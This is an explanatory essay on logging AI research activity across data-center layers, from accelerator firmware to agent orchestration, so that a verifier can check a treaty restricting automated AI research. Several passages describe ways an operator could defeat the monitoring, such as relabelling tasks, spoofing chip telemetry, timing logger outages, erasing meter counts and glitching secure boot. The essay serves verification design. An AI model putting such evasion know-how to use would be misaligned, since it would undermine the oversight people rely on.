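# Where in the data center to log AI research activity

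## The layers of an AI data center and what each can record

An AI data center is a building full of accelerators, together with the servers, networks and software that supply them with work. Accelerators are the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Almost every layer of the data center can keep a log. Chips report their power draw, schedulers store a line for each job, and the software that runs AI agents stores what the agents wrote and did. Companies use these logs for billing, repairs and security. They could also help check whether a state has kept a promise about AI research.

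Suppose a state has agreed to restrict automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems carry out largely by themselves. A verifier (a foreign state, an international body or a regulator) reads records to check that the state is complying, and does not trust the party it is checking. Much of the evidence has to come from inside data centers, where the verifier depends on the operator, whoever runs the data center or its software and whose conduct is in question. Some layers of a data center are hard for the operator to falsify but record little about research. Others describe research in full sentences, but the operator's own programmers maintain the software that stores these descriptions.

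### An agreement that would need such records

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia data-center GPU, to be in a declared facility. It also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train, but not applied work such as medical diagnosis. A technical body would sort the restricted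 research into a controlled category, which states must monitor, and a banned one.

No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues themselves write that the political will for one does not yet exist. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither has any means of verification or enforcement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Technical work continues, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts the candidate methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and finds that they vary in maturity.

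To check the research restrictions, the 2025 draft suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment, and placing auditors inside high-risk organizations. This focus on people was reasonable in August 2025, when, in the draft's assessment, existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable of advancing the field much by their own work. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) now expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. His catalog of 28 verification mechanisms therefore includes auditable records of code changes and computing workloads, classifiers that screen text entering and leaving models, and monitoring of chip activity. He adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and normative objections than closely monitoring human researchers.

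For a verifier's purposes, AI research activity is a loop in which an AI agent (a model that software runs step after step, with access to tools) proposes an idea, writes code to test it, launches an experiment, reads the results and starts again. The loop leaves two kinds of trace in a data center. Proposing, coding and reading are inference, which means running a finished model. The experiment is often a training run, and it may use different chips in a different hall.

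### From the chip up to the agent

The bottom layer of the stack is the accelerator and its firmware, the device's built-in software, which runs beneath the operating system. Firmware starts the chip, enforces its limits and provides telemetry, which is data about the device itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The manufacturer normally writes and signs the firmware, but the operator decides when to install a new version, and Scher and colleagues warn that chip owners could choose not to update.

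Network and management hardware surrounds the chips. Switches and network cards carry data between servers. Some of these cards, called data processing units (DPUs), have their own processor and operating system and can handle traffic independently of the server. A server's board usually holds a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that monitors and restarts the server. Outside firms make these devices, but the data center's staff configure them and hold the administrator passwords. A verifier could also add its own equipment at this layer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers network taps that would intercept data passing between accelerators, and analog sensors that would measure quantities such as power use.

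The hypervisor divides a physical server into virtual machines and controls what each one can access, including accelerators. In a rented data center, the cloud company normally runs it, and customers cannot change it. Some AI clusters have no hypervisor, and the nearest equivalent is the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a recorder for AI agents. Its probe in the kernel intercepts system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, and a separate collector assembles them into bundles of evidence.

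The job scheduler assigns jobs to machines and sets when they run. A researcher or an AI agent submits a script and requests a number of accelerators for a number of hours. The scheduler queues the job, starts it and records how it ended. Whoever manages the cluster controls the scheduler. That may be the cloud company or the AI developer, depending on the contract.

Requests for model output pass through the inference gateway before reaching the model. The AI developer that serves the model normally runs the gateway, which checks the caller's credentials, counts tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and can store the full text of each request and reply. Many developers already apply classifiers to this traffic to detect prohibited uses, as Scher notes, so its content could also be recorded.

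Agent orchestration is the software that gives AI agents their tasks and tools, runs the agents in sequence or in parallel, and stores a record of their steps. The developer's research staff write or configure it, and they can change it on any working day.

A company that owns its data centers and develops models controls all six layers. If the developer rents its machines, control is often divided between the owner and the developer near the job scheduler, and either firm could be the operator under inspection.

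### One experiment, six records

In this invented example, an agent at an AI company has an idea for a new training method. It writes the code and tests the method on 64 accelerators for 6 hours, or 384 accelerator-hours. In the process it makes 2,000 model calls, some to plan and write the code and others to interpret the results. The lines below are also invented, but each contains the kind of information its layer handles.

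| Logging layer | Who normally controls it | Line for this experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and firmware | Manufacturer writes it, data center installs it | Accelerator 0417: 09:00–15:00, mean power 640 W, 71 GB of memory in use (and 63 similar lines) |
| Network and management hardware | Data center's infrastructure staff | Servers 1–8: 690 TB exchanged among themselves, 09:00–15:00; no restarts |
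| Hypervisor | Owner of the machines | Virtual machines 201–208, account R7: 8 accelerators attached to each at 08:58, released at 15:03 |
| Job scheduler | Manager of the cluster | Job 88213, user agent-3, project "optim-b": 64 accelerators, 6 h, script train.py, finished normally |
| Inference gateway | AI developer | Account R7: 2,000 requests, 08:10–15:40, 38 million tokens in, 1.9 million out; text stored |
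| Agent orchestration | Developer's research staff | Task "cut training cost": proposed update rule B, wrote train.py, ran job 88213, error 2.31 against 2.38 for the old rule, kept rule B |

Limits on computing power would not catch this experiment. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, which is about 2,800 accelerator-hours. If the 64 accelerators are H100s running at the same efficiency, 384 accelerator-hours come to roughly 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about a seventh of the draft treaty's threshold for requiring approval. The cluster is large enough to be in a declared facility, but the run itself does not need approval. The run is also far smaller than the uses Baker and colleagues set out to verify, which occupy thousands of chips for months.

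The example run in the table is also not unusually small for research. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took less than 8 H100-equivalents of capacity to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP of total computation. So if the run breaks the treaty, it does so because of what the agent was testing, and a verifier needs a record of the work's purpose.

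Semantic richness is how much a record conveys about the meaning of the work, such as which experiment ran and why. The accelerator's line conveys very little. Sixty-four chips adapting a model to read X-rays for six hours, which the draft treaty would allow, could leave much the same power and memory readings. Security researchers call the distance between such low-level observations and the facts an observer wants the semantic gap. The scheduler's line adds a project name and a script, though the name need not describe the work. The gateway's stored text would let a reader follow the agent's reasoning call by call, but someone would have to read 38 million tokens or trust a classifier to do so. The orchestration line contains the idea, the test and the verdict in one place.

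Tamper resistance is how hard it is for the operator to alter, omit or invent records without the verifier noticing. The layers rank in roughly the reverse order on this measure. An employee can disguise the task in the orchestration log by editing a text field. Disguising the accelerator's six hours of work is harder, because the operator has to defeat the manufacturer's signed firmware or interfere with the readings at their source. Even then, an independent power meter on the rack might show the difference.

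The advantage of the lower layers depends partly on hoped-for improvements in hardware. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification, and expect that states could circumvent both on-chip and off-chip methods until research has made substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that attempts to cheat come from well-resourced states, and describes how an attacker who extracted a chip's private key could fake reports of its location. The attacker could equally use the key to sign a fake activity log. A company trying to hide one project from a domestic regulator is a weaker adversary, and existing hardware may be secure enough against it.

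### Altered, missing and false records

Tamper resistance covers several abilities because a record can fail in more than one way. Someone can alter it after the event, the event can be missing from the log, or the software can write a false entry to begin with. Defenses against one of these failures often don't protect against the others.

Alteration is the easiest to deal with. A hash is a short digest of a piece of data that changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing Tuesday's entry breaks the link to Wednesday's. *AI Identity* (2026) describes AuditableLLM, a framework that logs each update to a language model this way, and calls undetected modification of an entry computationally infeasible. That holds only if someone outside the operator's control already has a copy of a later hash. Otherwise, the operator can change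 Tuesday's entry and recompute every hash after it.

The hash chain does not reveal events that were never logged. If the agent in the example had started its experiment without going through the orchestration software, the software would have recorded nothing, and every hash would still match. Finding such gaps requires comparing the log with another source. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares an agent's own list of steps with three independent logs, of tool messages, shell commands and file changes, and so can catch an agent that creates files while reporting no file activity. The agent cannot edit those three logs, but the operator can, because it builds the container in which the agent and the interceptors run. The method therefore protects a company from its agents but does little to help a foreign verifier check the company.

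The more promising comparison for a verifier is with a total that it can establish independently. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, others check the entries, and the data center then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The 64 accelerators supply 1,536 accelerator-hours in a day. If the registry lists only 1,152, the other 384 are unexplained. The operator may reply that the chips were idle, and trustworthy power readings could show whether that is true. This check does not work at the gateway, because nobody knows in advance how many model calls to expect in a day. Scher thinks a company could add AI research to the uses its classifiers already look for with little difficulty, but would find it much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything. Completeness is one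 of the three requirements for a classical reference monitor, a checking mechanism that programs cannot avoid, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough to verify.

Neither defense catches an entry that was false from the start. If the operator has the orchestration software describe the experiment as "adapt radiology model", the log is still complete and unedited, and the accelerator-hours still add up. A digital signature doesn't help either, because it proves only that the holder of a certain key produced the entry. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares an agent's action log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, which may be honest and careful but rests on the crew's word. The paper contrasts the logbook with a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

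Attestation is the usual way to give computer records some of the trust placed in a flight recorder's data. It is a signed statement by hardware about which software or configuration it is running. In the version Sokolov describes, a server contains a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip with its own signing key. As the server starts, the module accumulates measurements of the components the server loads in registers, whose final values depend on what loaded and in what order. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the module signs it together with the register values, which stops the operator from replaying an old answer. The verifier then compares the values with those of an approved configuration. If the operator has replaced the approved logging program with one that invents entries, the values will not match, provided the logging program was among the components measured.

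The verifier now has to trust whoever made the security chip, which is a significant concern when the chip comes from one of the rival states. Attestation also does not verify the content of the entries. If somebody types "adapt radiology model" as the task description, a genuine, unmodified orchestration program will store it even if it is false, and the hardware's attestation of that program will still be valid.

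## Three tests for a trustworthy logging point

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, including some with none, to share the same computers. Many would write and run their own programs, and a hostile programmer could use that access to take over the operating system and read other people's secrets. The Air Force commissioned a panel to plan research on the problem, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out its conclusions. The central idea was the reference monitor, which *Volume 2* of the study (Anderson, 1972) credits to earlier work by the computer scientists Lampson, Graham and Denning.

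A reference is an attempt by a program to use something else in the computer, such as a file, a device or another program. The permissions can be laid out as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell lists what that user or program may do with that thing, for example read a file but not change it. A reference monitor checks the relevant cell before every access and refuses anything not allowed there.

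Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do this checking:

- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- The system invokes it on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because one that an attacker can alter protects nothing. Every program must go through the check, because any program that skips it becomes part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small. The mechanism must be small enough to examine in full, because otherwise nobody can know that the checking works in all cases.

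Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed all three tests. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not cover every access. If the operating system is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered far too many to analyse. The system also failed the tampering test, because several teams had already broken into it in security exercises.

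### The tests applied to logs

For a log, the requirement to check every access means that no work can happen without passing the logging point. An administrator who can log in to the servers directly can start an experiment that the job scheduler never records. Data centers have ordinary reasons to allow such access, such as letting repair staff run test programs on a faulty machine. Anderson's rule about exempt programs applies here too, so any tool that can start work without creating a log entry is part of the logging system and needs the same scrutiny.

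A claim of completeness also means little unless the verifier knows which chips are behind the logging point. A logger could capture every job in one hall and nothing in the hall next door.

A logging point passes the tampering test if the operator can't change the code, the key or the stored record. With access to the code, the operator can install a version that skips jobs with a certain project name. With the key, it can sign a false log written on another computer without touching the logger. If it holds the only copy of the record, even a hash chain won't reveal its edits. The US Department of Defense (1985), in its criteria for grading computer systems that handle classified data, required protection of audit data against modification and unauthorized destruction, and continuous protection of the security mechanisms themselves. A software update may cause a logger that passed inspection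 to fail the test, so Anderson wanted evaluators to certify a system again after every change.

The size test becomes whether the verifier can inspect all the software on which the record depends. The Department of Defense calls the security-relevant portions of a system the trusted computing base. For a logging point, that means everything that could make the record wrong, which is usually much more than the logging program. For example, a 2,000-line program might get a list of running jobs from the operating system, sign it and send it to the verifier. An inspector could read the program in a day or two, but a modified operating system could leave a job off the list, and the program would still sign it. The operating system is therefore in the trusted computing base, as are the firmware that starts the machine and the compiler that translated the source code. Linux, which most AI clusters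 run, has tens of millions of lines of code. Any one machine uses only a fraction of them, but that fraction is still larger than the system that Anderson thought nobody could analyse.

Hiring skilled attackers to try to break the logger may not spare a verifier all this reading. Anderson was skeptical of such "tiger teams". Every known team had succeeded as of 1972, but a successful attack reveals only some of the flaws. If a team failed, the security of the system would still be unknown.

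Another approach is to make the trusted computing base so small that it contains hardly any software. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system in which network taps capture evidence of what ran. The operator keeps the evidence, and the verifier receives only signed hashes of it. Later, the verifier can pick a random sample and require the operator to load it into a secure environment, which releases a summary in an agreed format. Repeated computation and cross-checks replace trust in the digital parts, so both sides would need to trust only some analog components, which they can inspect. The design is at an early stage. A forum version of the paper, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, invites readers to find flaws in the design before anyone attacks the system in a laboratory.

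### When the logger fails

A reference monitor allows or blocks an action, while a logger normally just records it. If the reference monitor fails, the program waiting for its approval can't proceed, but an experiment continues unrecorded when its logger fails.

A control fails closed if work stops when the control is unavailable, and fails open if work continues. An electric lock that stays shut in a power cut fails closed. The lock on a fire exit should fail open, because trapping people inside is worse than letting someone in.

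Companies often have good reasons to let their loggers fail open, so that work continues unlogged when the logger fails. Few would want a full disk on a logging server to halt an expensive training run. But a verifier has to consider that the operator may be able to cause the failure and choose when it happens. A logger that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year, which is enough time to run fourteen six-hour experiments in a row on the same 64 accelerators.

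A logger can fail closed only if it sits in the path of the work and records each job before the job starts. When a job arrives, the logger writes an entry, sends a hash of the entry to the verifier's computer and waits for a receipt before releasing the accelerators. If the job started first, a crash before the logger wrote the entry would leave the job unrecorded. A logger built this way is a gate that lets work through only if a record exists, and Anderson's requirements apply to it almost unchanged.

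The obvious drawback is that a fault in the logger or in the connection to the verifier can stop the whole data center. A hostile verifier could also withhold receipts to delay a rival's work. The two sides might compromise by letting jobs start without receipts for up to an hour, but the operator could rewrite the new entries during that hour.

A logger that only copies passing traffic can't stop it, so the logger always fails open: if it breaks, traffic continues unrecorded. To make these gaps visible, the logger can number its entries and send the verifier a signed message every minute, even when nothing is happening. The verifier can then tell from missing messages when monitoring was interrupted, but not what ran in the meantime. An agreement would still have to allow some outages, up to a limit, because equipment breaks. If the limit were ten hours a year, the operator could use that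 time to run something undeclared.

### The owner as the adversary

The Air Force owned its computers, and the enemy Anderson had in mind was a user at a terminal. The reference monitor did not have to handle physical security, identify users or protect communications, because Anderson assumed the Air Force would do these things with existing methods. That was reasonable for an organization that guarded its own computer rooms.

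Under an agreement on AI research, the operator guards the computer room. It hires the technicians, holds the administrator passwords and can open any server. The problems that Anderson set aside are therefore some of the easiest for the operator to exploit. A technician could move a power logger's sensor to a different rack without breaking into the logger, and the operator could open an account for its research agents under a hospital's name without forging a scheduler entry.

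Software updates are a similar problem. Anderson worried about trap doors, hidden ways to switch off a system's security controls, in software that the manufacturer maintained. Air Force sites installed updates without question, so an enemy could have slipped a trap door into one, although Anderson knew of no case of this happening. The proposed remedy was to have people with full security clearance write the security functions in a protected environment.

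The United States and China have no shared pool of cleared programmers to write the logger. If the operator writes it, the verifier will suspect that it omits things, and if the verifier writes it, the operator will suspect that it steals trade secrets. Both sides need to be able to inspect the whole mechanism, so keeping it small matters even more than it did to the Air Force.

### A facility made of small parts

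RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies this preference for small mechanisms to an entire building. The proposed facilities would run finished AI models and protect them from the most capable state attackers. The design divides each facility into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. Each component has only the features its job requires. For the most important components, engineers would use formal methods, such as mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification.

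Formal methods have advanced considerably since 1972, when Anderson reported that nobody had published a proof for a program longer than a few hundred lines and that even a minimal security system would need ten to a hundred times as many lines. RAND says its facilities could be built today with proven technologies, but it also recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so its claim is an engineering judgment that has not yet been demonstrated in a working facility.

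The report also acknowledges that the facilities would be awkward to use, because outside connections would be limited, the software would be fixed and few people could enter. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints limit its wider use. Fixed software would be especially hard to reconcile with AI research, in which agents write new training code all day.

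A verifier could make a more modest request, that only the logger's software stay fixed while everything else in the data center can change. The Department of Defense criteria support this division in principle, noting that in the strongest systems the reference monitor allows most other components to be completely untrusted. The research code could then be as large and changeable as the company liked, provided it could not alter the logger or run without it.

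A foreign verifier may accept a proof that a logging component follows its specification and still doubt that the component in the rack is the one in the proof. The owner of a RAND facility does not have this problem, because RAND's design protects the owner's models from outsiders and the owner can supervise construction.

### Reliable records with little in them

A logger can pass all three tests and still give the verifier almost no new information. For example, a sealed counter inside every accelerator could record how many hours the chip has been active. No job could run without it, the operator couldn't change it, and its software would be a few hundred lines long. But the verifier could not use its record to distinguish the example experiment from permitted medical work on the same chips.

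The tests do not measure semantic richness because the reference monitor had a different purpose. It needed to identify who was requesting which file, and the system already had that information in a usable form. Anderson treated logging as a separate subject, "security surveillance", and distinguished what to detect from how to stop people bypassing the detector. The audit systems of 1972 were mostly built around accounting, and Anderson found them too inflexible to help security staff detect a breach or assess the damage. Any event might be of interest at some time, but not all at once, so staff should be able to change what the system recorded from day to day.

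That flexibility is hard to combine with a small, fixed logger, because adjustable settings add code and somebody must have the authority to change them. That authority would let the operator turn the detail down before a sensitive experiment, or let the verifier turn it up and collect trade secrets.

More informative records also tend to need more software. An activity counter requires little more than a clock and a signal from the chip. A logger that records why an agent kept a new update rule has to get the reason from the agent's own software, which then becomes part of the trusted computing base. The verifier has to inspect that software again after every change.

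## The case for logging in accelerator hardware and firmware

An AI company can rewrite its agent software, replace its job scheduler or log in to its servers directly, but it cannot do large-scale AI work without accelerators. In the example experiment, 64 chips draw power and move data for six hours, whatever the job is called and whether or not the scheduler has a record of it. The agent's 2,000 model calls also run on accelerators. A record made inside the chips would therefore cover both the experiment and the reasoning behind it, even if the work bypassed every logger higher in the stack.

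The number of devices to cover is also fairly small. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and a few companies design most of them. Because the chips handle the code and data directly, Baker and colleagues think built-in features could give a verifier the clearest view of the chips' work, whereas external devices have to infer it.

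Today's accelerators already produce plenty of readings. The difficulty is that the operator can change them before a verifier sees them.

### How a reading leaves the chip

Suppose that accelerator 0417 is drawing 640 watts at 10:00. On a typical Nvidia data center GPU, that figure reaches the log in five steps:

1. A sensor on the accelerator's circuit board measures the current and voltage.
2. Firmware inside the accelerator converts the measurement into watts.
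3. The driver, the part of the server's operating system that communicates with the accelerator, requests the figure from the firmware.
4. A software library called NVML (the NVIDIA Management Library) passes the figure from the driver to any program that asks for it.
5. A monitoring program asks at regular intervals, adds the time and the chip's number, and stores the result.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the driver communicates with the GPU System Processor, a small processor on the main chip. Nvidia signs the firmware that runs there. But the driver, the library and the monitoring program run on the server's ordinary processor, where the operator has the administrator password. The operator could install a modified library that returns 90 watts, a plausible figure for an idle chip, and the monitoring program would store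 that figure. Signing the log would not help because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out about security modules, the output is only as trustworthy as the input.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine readings through NVML once a second:

| Counter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of time the chip is computing |
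| Memory utilization | Share of time the chip is reading or writing its memory |
| Memory used | Megabytes in use |
| Power draw | Watts |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius |
| SM clock | Speed of the streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic |
| Memory clock | Speed of the memory |
| PCIe transmit | Data sent over the link between the accelerator and its server |
| PCIe receive | Data received over the same link |

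Every Nvidia GPU from the Pascal generation onwards provides these counters, and reading them does not measurably slow the chip. Over six hours, the 64 accelerators in the example would produce about 12.4 million values, with no project names among them. Rahman and Tajdari still built a classifier that used the pattern in such values to separate training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

That result assumes that the readings are genuine, which depends on who is hiding the training. A cloud customer of the kind Rahman and Tajdari consider controls its own programs but not the operating system beneath them, so the cloud company can collect the readings without the customer interfering. An operator that runs the whole data center controls all of the software, and they say the classifier works against such an operator only with three additional safeguards.

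### Three safeguards for the readings

A protected path for reading the counters prevents the operator from replacing a reading of 640 watts with 90. The monitoring agent would read the values inside an isolated area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware, or through a chain of firmware in which each component checks the next one's signature before starting it. The driver could still carry the result, but if the hardware had already signed it, any change by the driver would be detectable.

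Signing and replay protection secure the telemetry for the rest of the way to the verifier. A key held in the hardware signs the readings, so the operator cannot replace those from a secret experiment with those from a permitted job on another chip. With a signature alone, the operator could still record a genuine six-hour X-ray job on Monday and resend its readings on Tuesday. To prevent this, each message has to include a fresh number from the verifier, as in attestation.

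Verified start-up protects the monitoring software, including the classifier. Without it, the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference, then feed it genuine readings. Alternatively, the operator could send the signed readings to the verifier, which could run the classifier on its own computers and would have less software to check in the data center. But the operator might refuse, because second-by-second readings from every chip could reveal more about its business than a label would.

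None of these safeguards stops a technician from diverting some of the current around the sensor. An external power probe, such as the current clamp in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), could provide a separate measurement.

### Meters that the operator cannot reset

O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop to review four uses of hardware in AI governance: reporting on training and inference, checking how chips are connected, locating chips, and requiring a license to use them. The proposal relevant to logging activity is compute accounting, in which the chip signs a measurement of how much work it has done.

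The chip would generate a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays inside a security module, and the public key goes into a registry. A meter counts something that rises with use, such as clock cycles or arithmetic operations, and the module signs the total. The verifier uses the public key to check that the total came from that chip.

AI chips already have performance counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. Engineers use them to find faults and speed up programs, and can reset them at will. A secure meter would count many of the same things but could be reset only under agreed conditions, such as when a license is renewed.

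The running total would also have to survive a power cut. Permanent flash memory is too slow to store every operation and wears out with frequent writing, so the chip might keep the total in ordinary memory and copy it to flash once an hour. An operator could then work for 59 minutes, cut the power and erase the unsaved part of the count. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the final value. Alternatively, the chip could round the total up every time it starts, which would remove the incentive to cut the power.

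Security modules and performance counters exist, but nobody has yet combined them into a meter that could support a treaty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He considers adapting the existing counters the cheapest option but also the weakest against an adversary, because software can reach the counters through firmware interfaces.

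Another design Ansari reviews would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each permitting a limited amount of work before it needs a new license. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would take up at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or 0.5%. Space on the chip is therefore not the main obstacle, but time may be. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to enter use.

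### A second processor beside the accelerator

A meter gives the verifier only a total, but a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let the verifier examine the work being measured. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) introduces the idea. It is the first of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

The design has two main parts. A small guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from physical interference. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor's hardware to enter the accelerator. The verifier would then have an independent record of what went in and out, so it would not have to trust the accelerator's internal workings.

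To log activity, the processor could copy the accelerator's memory at random moments and store a hash of each copy. During an audit, the developer would have to produce the full copies, together with the code and data that explain how the contents changed between them. This record contains far more information than power and temperature readings, but showing all of it to an auditor would expose the developer's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne therefore also propose automated checks, after which the processor would release only a signed certificate that the work complied.

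If the enclosure's purpose is verification, it only needs to be tamper-evident, which means an inspector can see that someone has opened it. If the device also has to prevent future violations, it must disable the accelerator before an intruder can bypass the rules. One option is to surround the hardware with a fine conducting mesh. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, which triggers a capacitor that burns out part of the chip.

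Some of the components exist. A flexHEG prototype takes high-resolution power measurements, and IBM and the company Private Machines sell protected cryptographic devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. However, those devices have to remove far less heat than the 1,200 watts that Nvidia's B200 can produce. The full system is still a proposal, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules".

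How soon a verifier could have a hardware logging device depends mostly on whether the device is built into the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. An add-on could come sooner. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing accelerators.

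### How chip records do on the three tests

Logging in the chip best meets the requirement to cover every access. A meter in the silicon advances whether a scheduler, an agent or a technician started the job. If a program that takes readings once a second stops for an hour, it records nothing for that hour, but a meter's next total includes the work done during the gap. The verifier still needs a reliable inventory of the chips.

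Licensing could make the log fail closed. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme in which a chip works until it has used up its license, then slows down or stops until it gets another. A hostile verifier could withhold licenses, just as it could withhold receipts. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which certain of the operator's chips issue the licenses while the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would know about every license but could not block any.

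Tamper resistance is much less certain. Secure boot, which allows a chip to start only with firmware signed by an approved party, is a real barrier to an operator installing a false logger. But Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone briefly disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Defenses exist, such as repeating the check, but secure hardware has a mixed record overall. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Petrie and Aarne cannot say what it would cost per device, but they think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures.

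The cost per device matters because tampering with thousands of chips is expensive and leaves evidence. Ansari therefore argues that hardware for treaties should aim to make tampering evident, as in nuclear inspections, rather than impossible. That standard suits large training runs better than research. If an operator has altered 500 of the 10,000 accelerators in a facility, an inspector who opens 50 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the operator has altered only the 64 it needs for the example experiment, the chance falls to about 27%, and the inspector would have to open around 460 chips to raise it to 95%. The operator could use the same 64 chips for a different secret experiment every day.

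The size of the trusted computing base depends on where the logger runs. A meter and its signing module could be small enough to examine completely. Firmware on the GPU System Processor would run alongside other code, which would also have to be trusted because that processor can access everything in the GPU. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on Nvidia's on-chip processors appears to have formal proofs, but the designs are generally proprietary, and a foreign verifier would need to inspect both the proofs and the chip. A separate guarantee processor avoids much of this problem, although every automated check of the developer's code would make it larger.

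### The company that signs the firmware

The main objection to this layer is that it replaces trust in the operator with trust in the chip vendor. Secure boot keeps out the operator's firmware because the chip runs only firmware the vendor has signed. But the vendor can sign firmware that undercounts the work at certain sites, or that sends out more information than the agreement allows. The verifier also cannot add a logger to existing firmware without the vendor's help.

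Many domestic regulators can accept this bargain, even though the vendor earns its money from the companies under inspection. It is much harder to accept between the United States and China. Nvidia is an American company, so Chinese inspectors would have to consider that the US government could order it to sign a false logger for American data centers. China might also fear that a logger in its own Nvidia chips was a tool for spying or sabotage. American inspectors would have the same worries about a Chinese data center that used Huawei chips.

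Such suspicion has a precedent. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which gave government agencies a way to listen to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues write that concerns about privacy and security flaws prevented its wide adoption.

One response is to take the power to approve firmware away from the vendor. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's key and transfer approval to a verifier, but the operator would then have to fear the verifier instead. O'Gara and colleagues suggest what might be a better arrangement, in which the chip accepts an update only if several countries have approved it. This would deal with future firmware but not with a backdoor already in the silicon.

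The parties could make the logging hardware separately. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest running the same instructions on three processors from different manufacturers and taking the majority result, so that one dishonest manufacturer could not falsify it alone. Baker and colleagues describe a similar approach for add-on devices. Both sides would use the same simple, open design, oversee production, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. The operator would physically limit what the devices could transmit, so that they could not send its secrets abroad.

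I find add-on devices the most convincing answer to vendor dependence, but they give up part of the original advantage of the chip.

A device plugged into a spare slot in the server can read the accelerator's memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator may be able to falsify the data as it passes through several other components. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which shields data from the rest of the server, currently blocks such access. Devices that only measure from outside don't need a slot but are less precise, and Baker and colleagues expect that keeping margins of error small might require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which means making and installing millions of them.

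Another approach doesn't rely on trusting the vendor's readings or a new device. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes running cryptographic puzzles on the GPU and timing them, which can reveal whether the chip is busy with other large-scale work. A related test requires the GPU to keep a set of data in its memory. If the operator moves the data out to make room for something else, the GPU takes longer to retrieve it. These tests need no proprietary firmware or secure enclave, but they take up some of the chip's time and memory, and an unexpected delay shows that the chip was doing other work without identifying that work.

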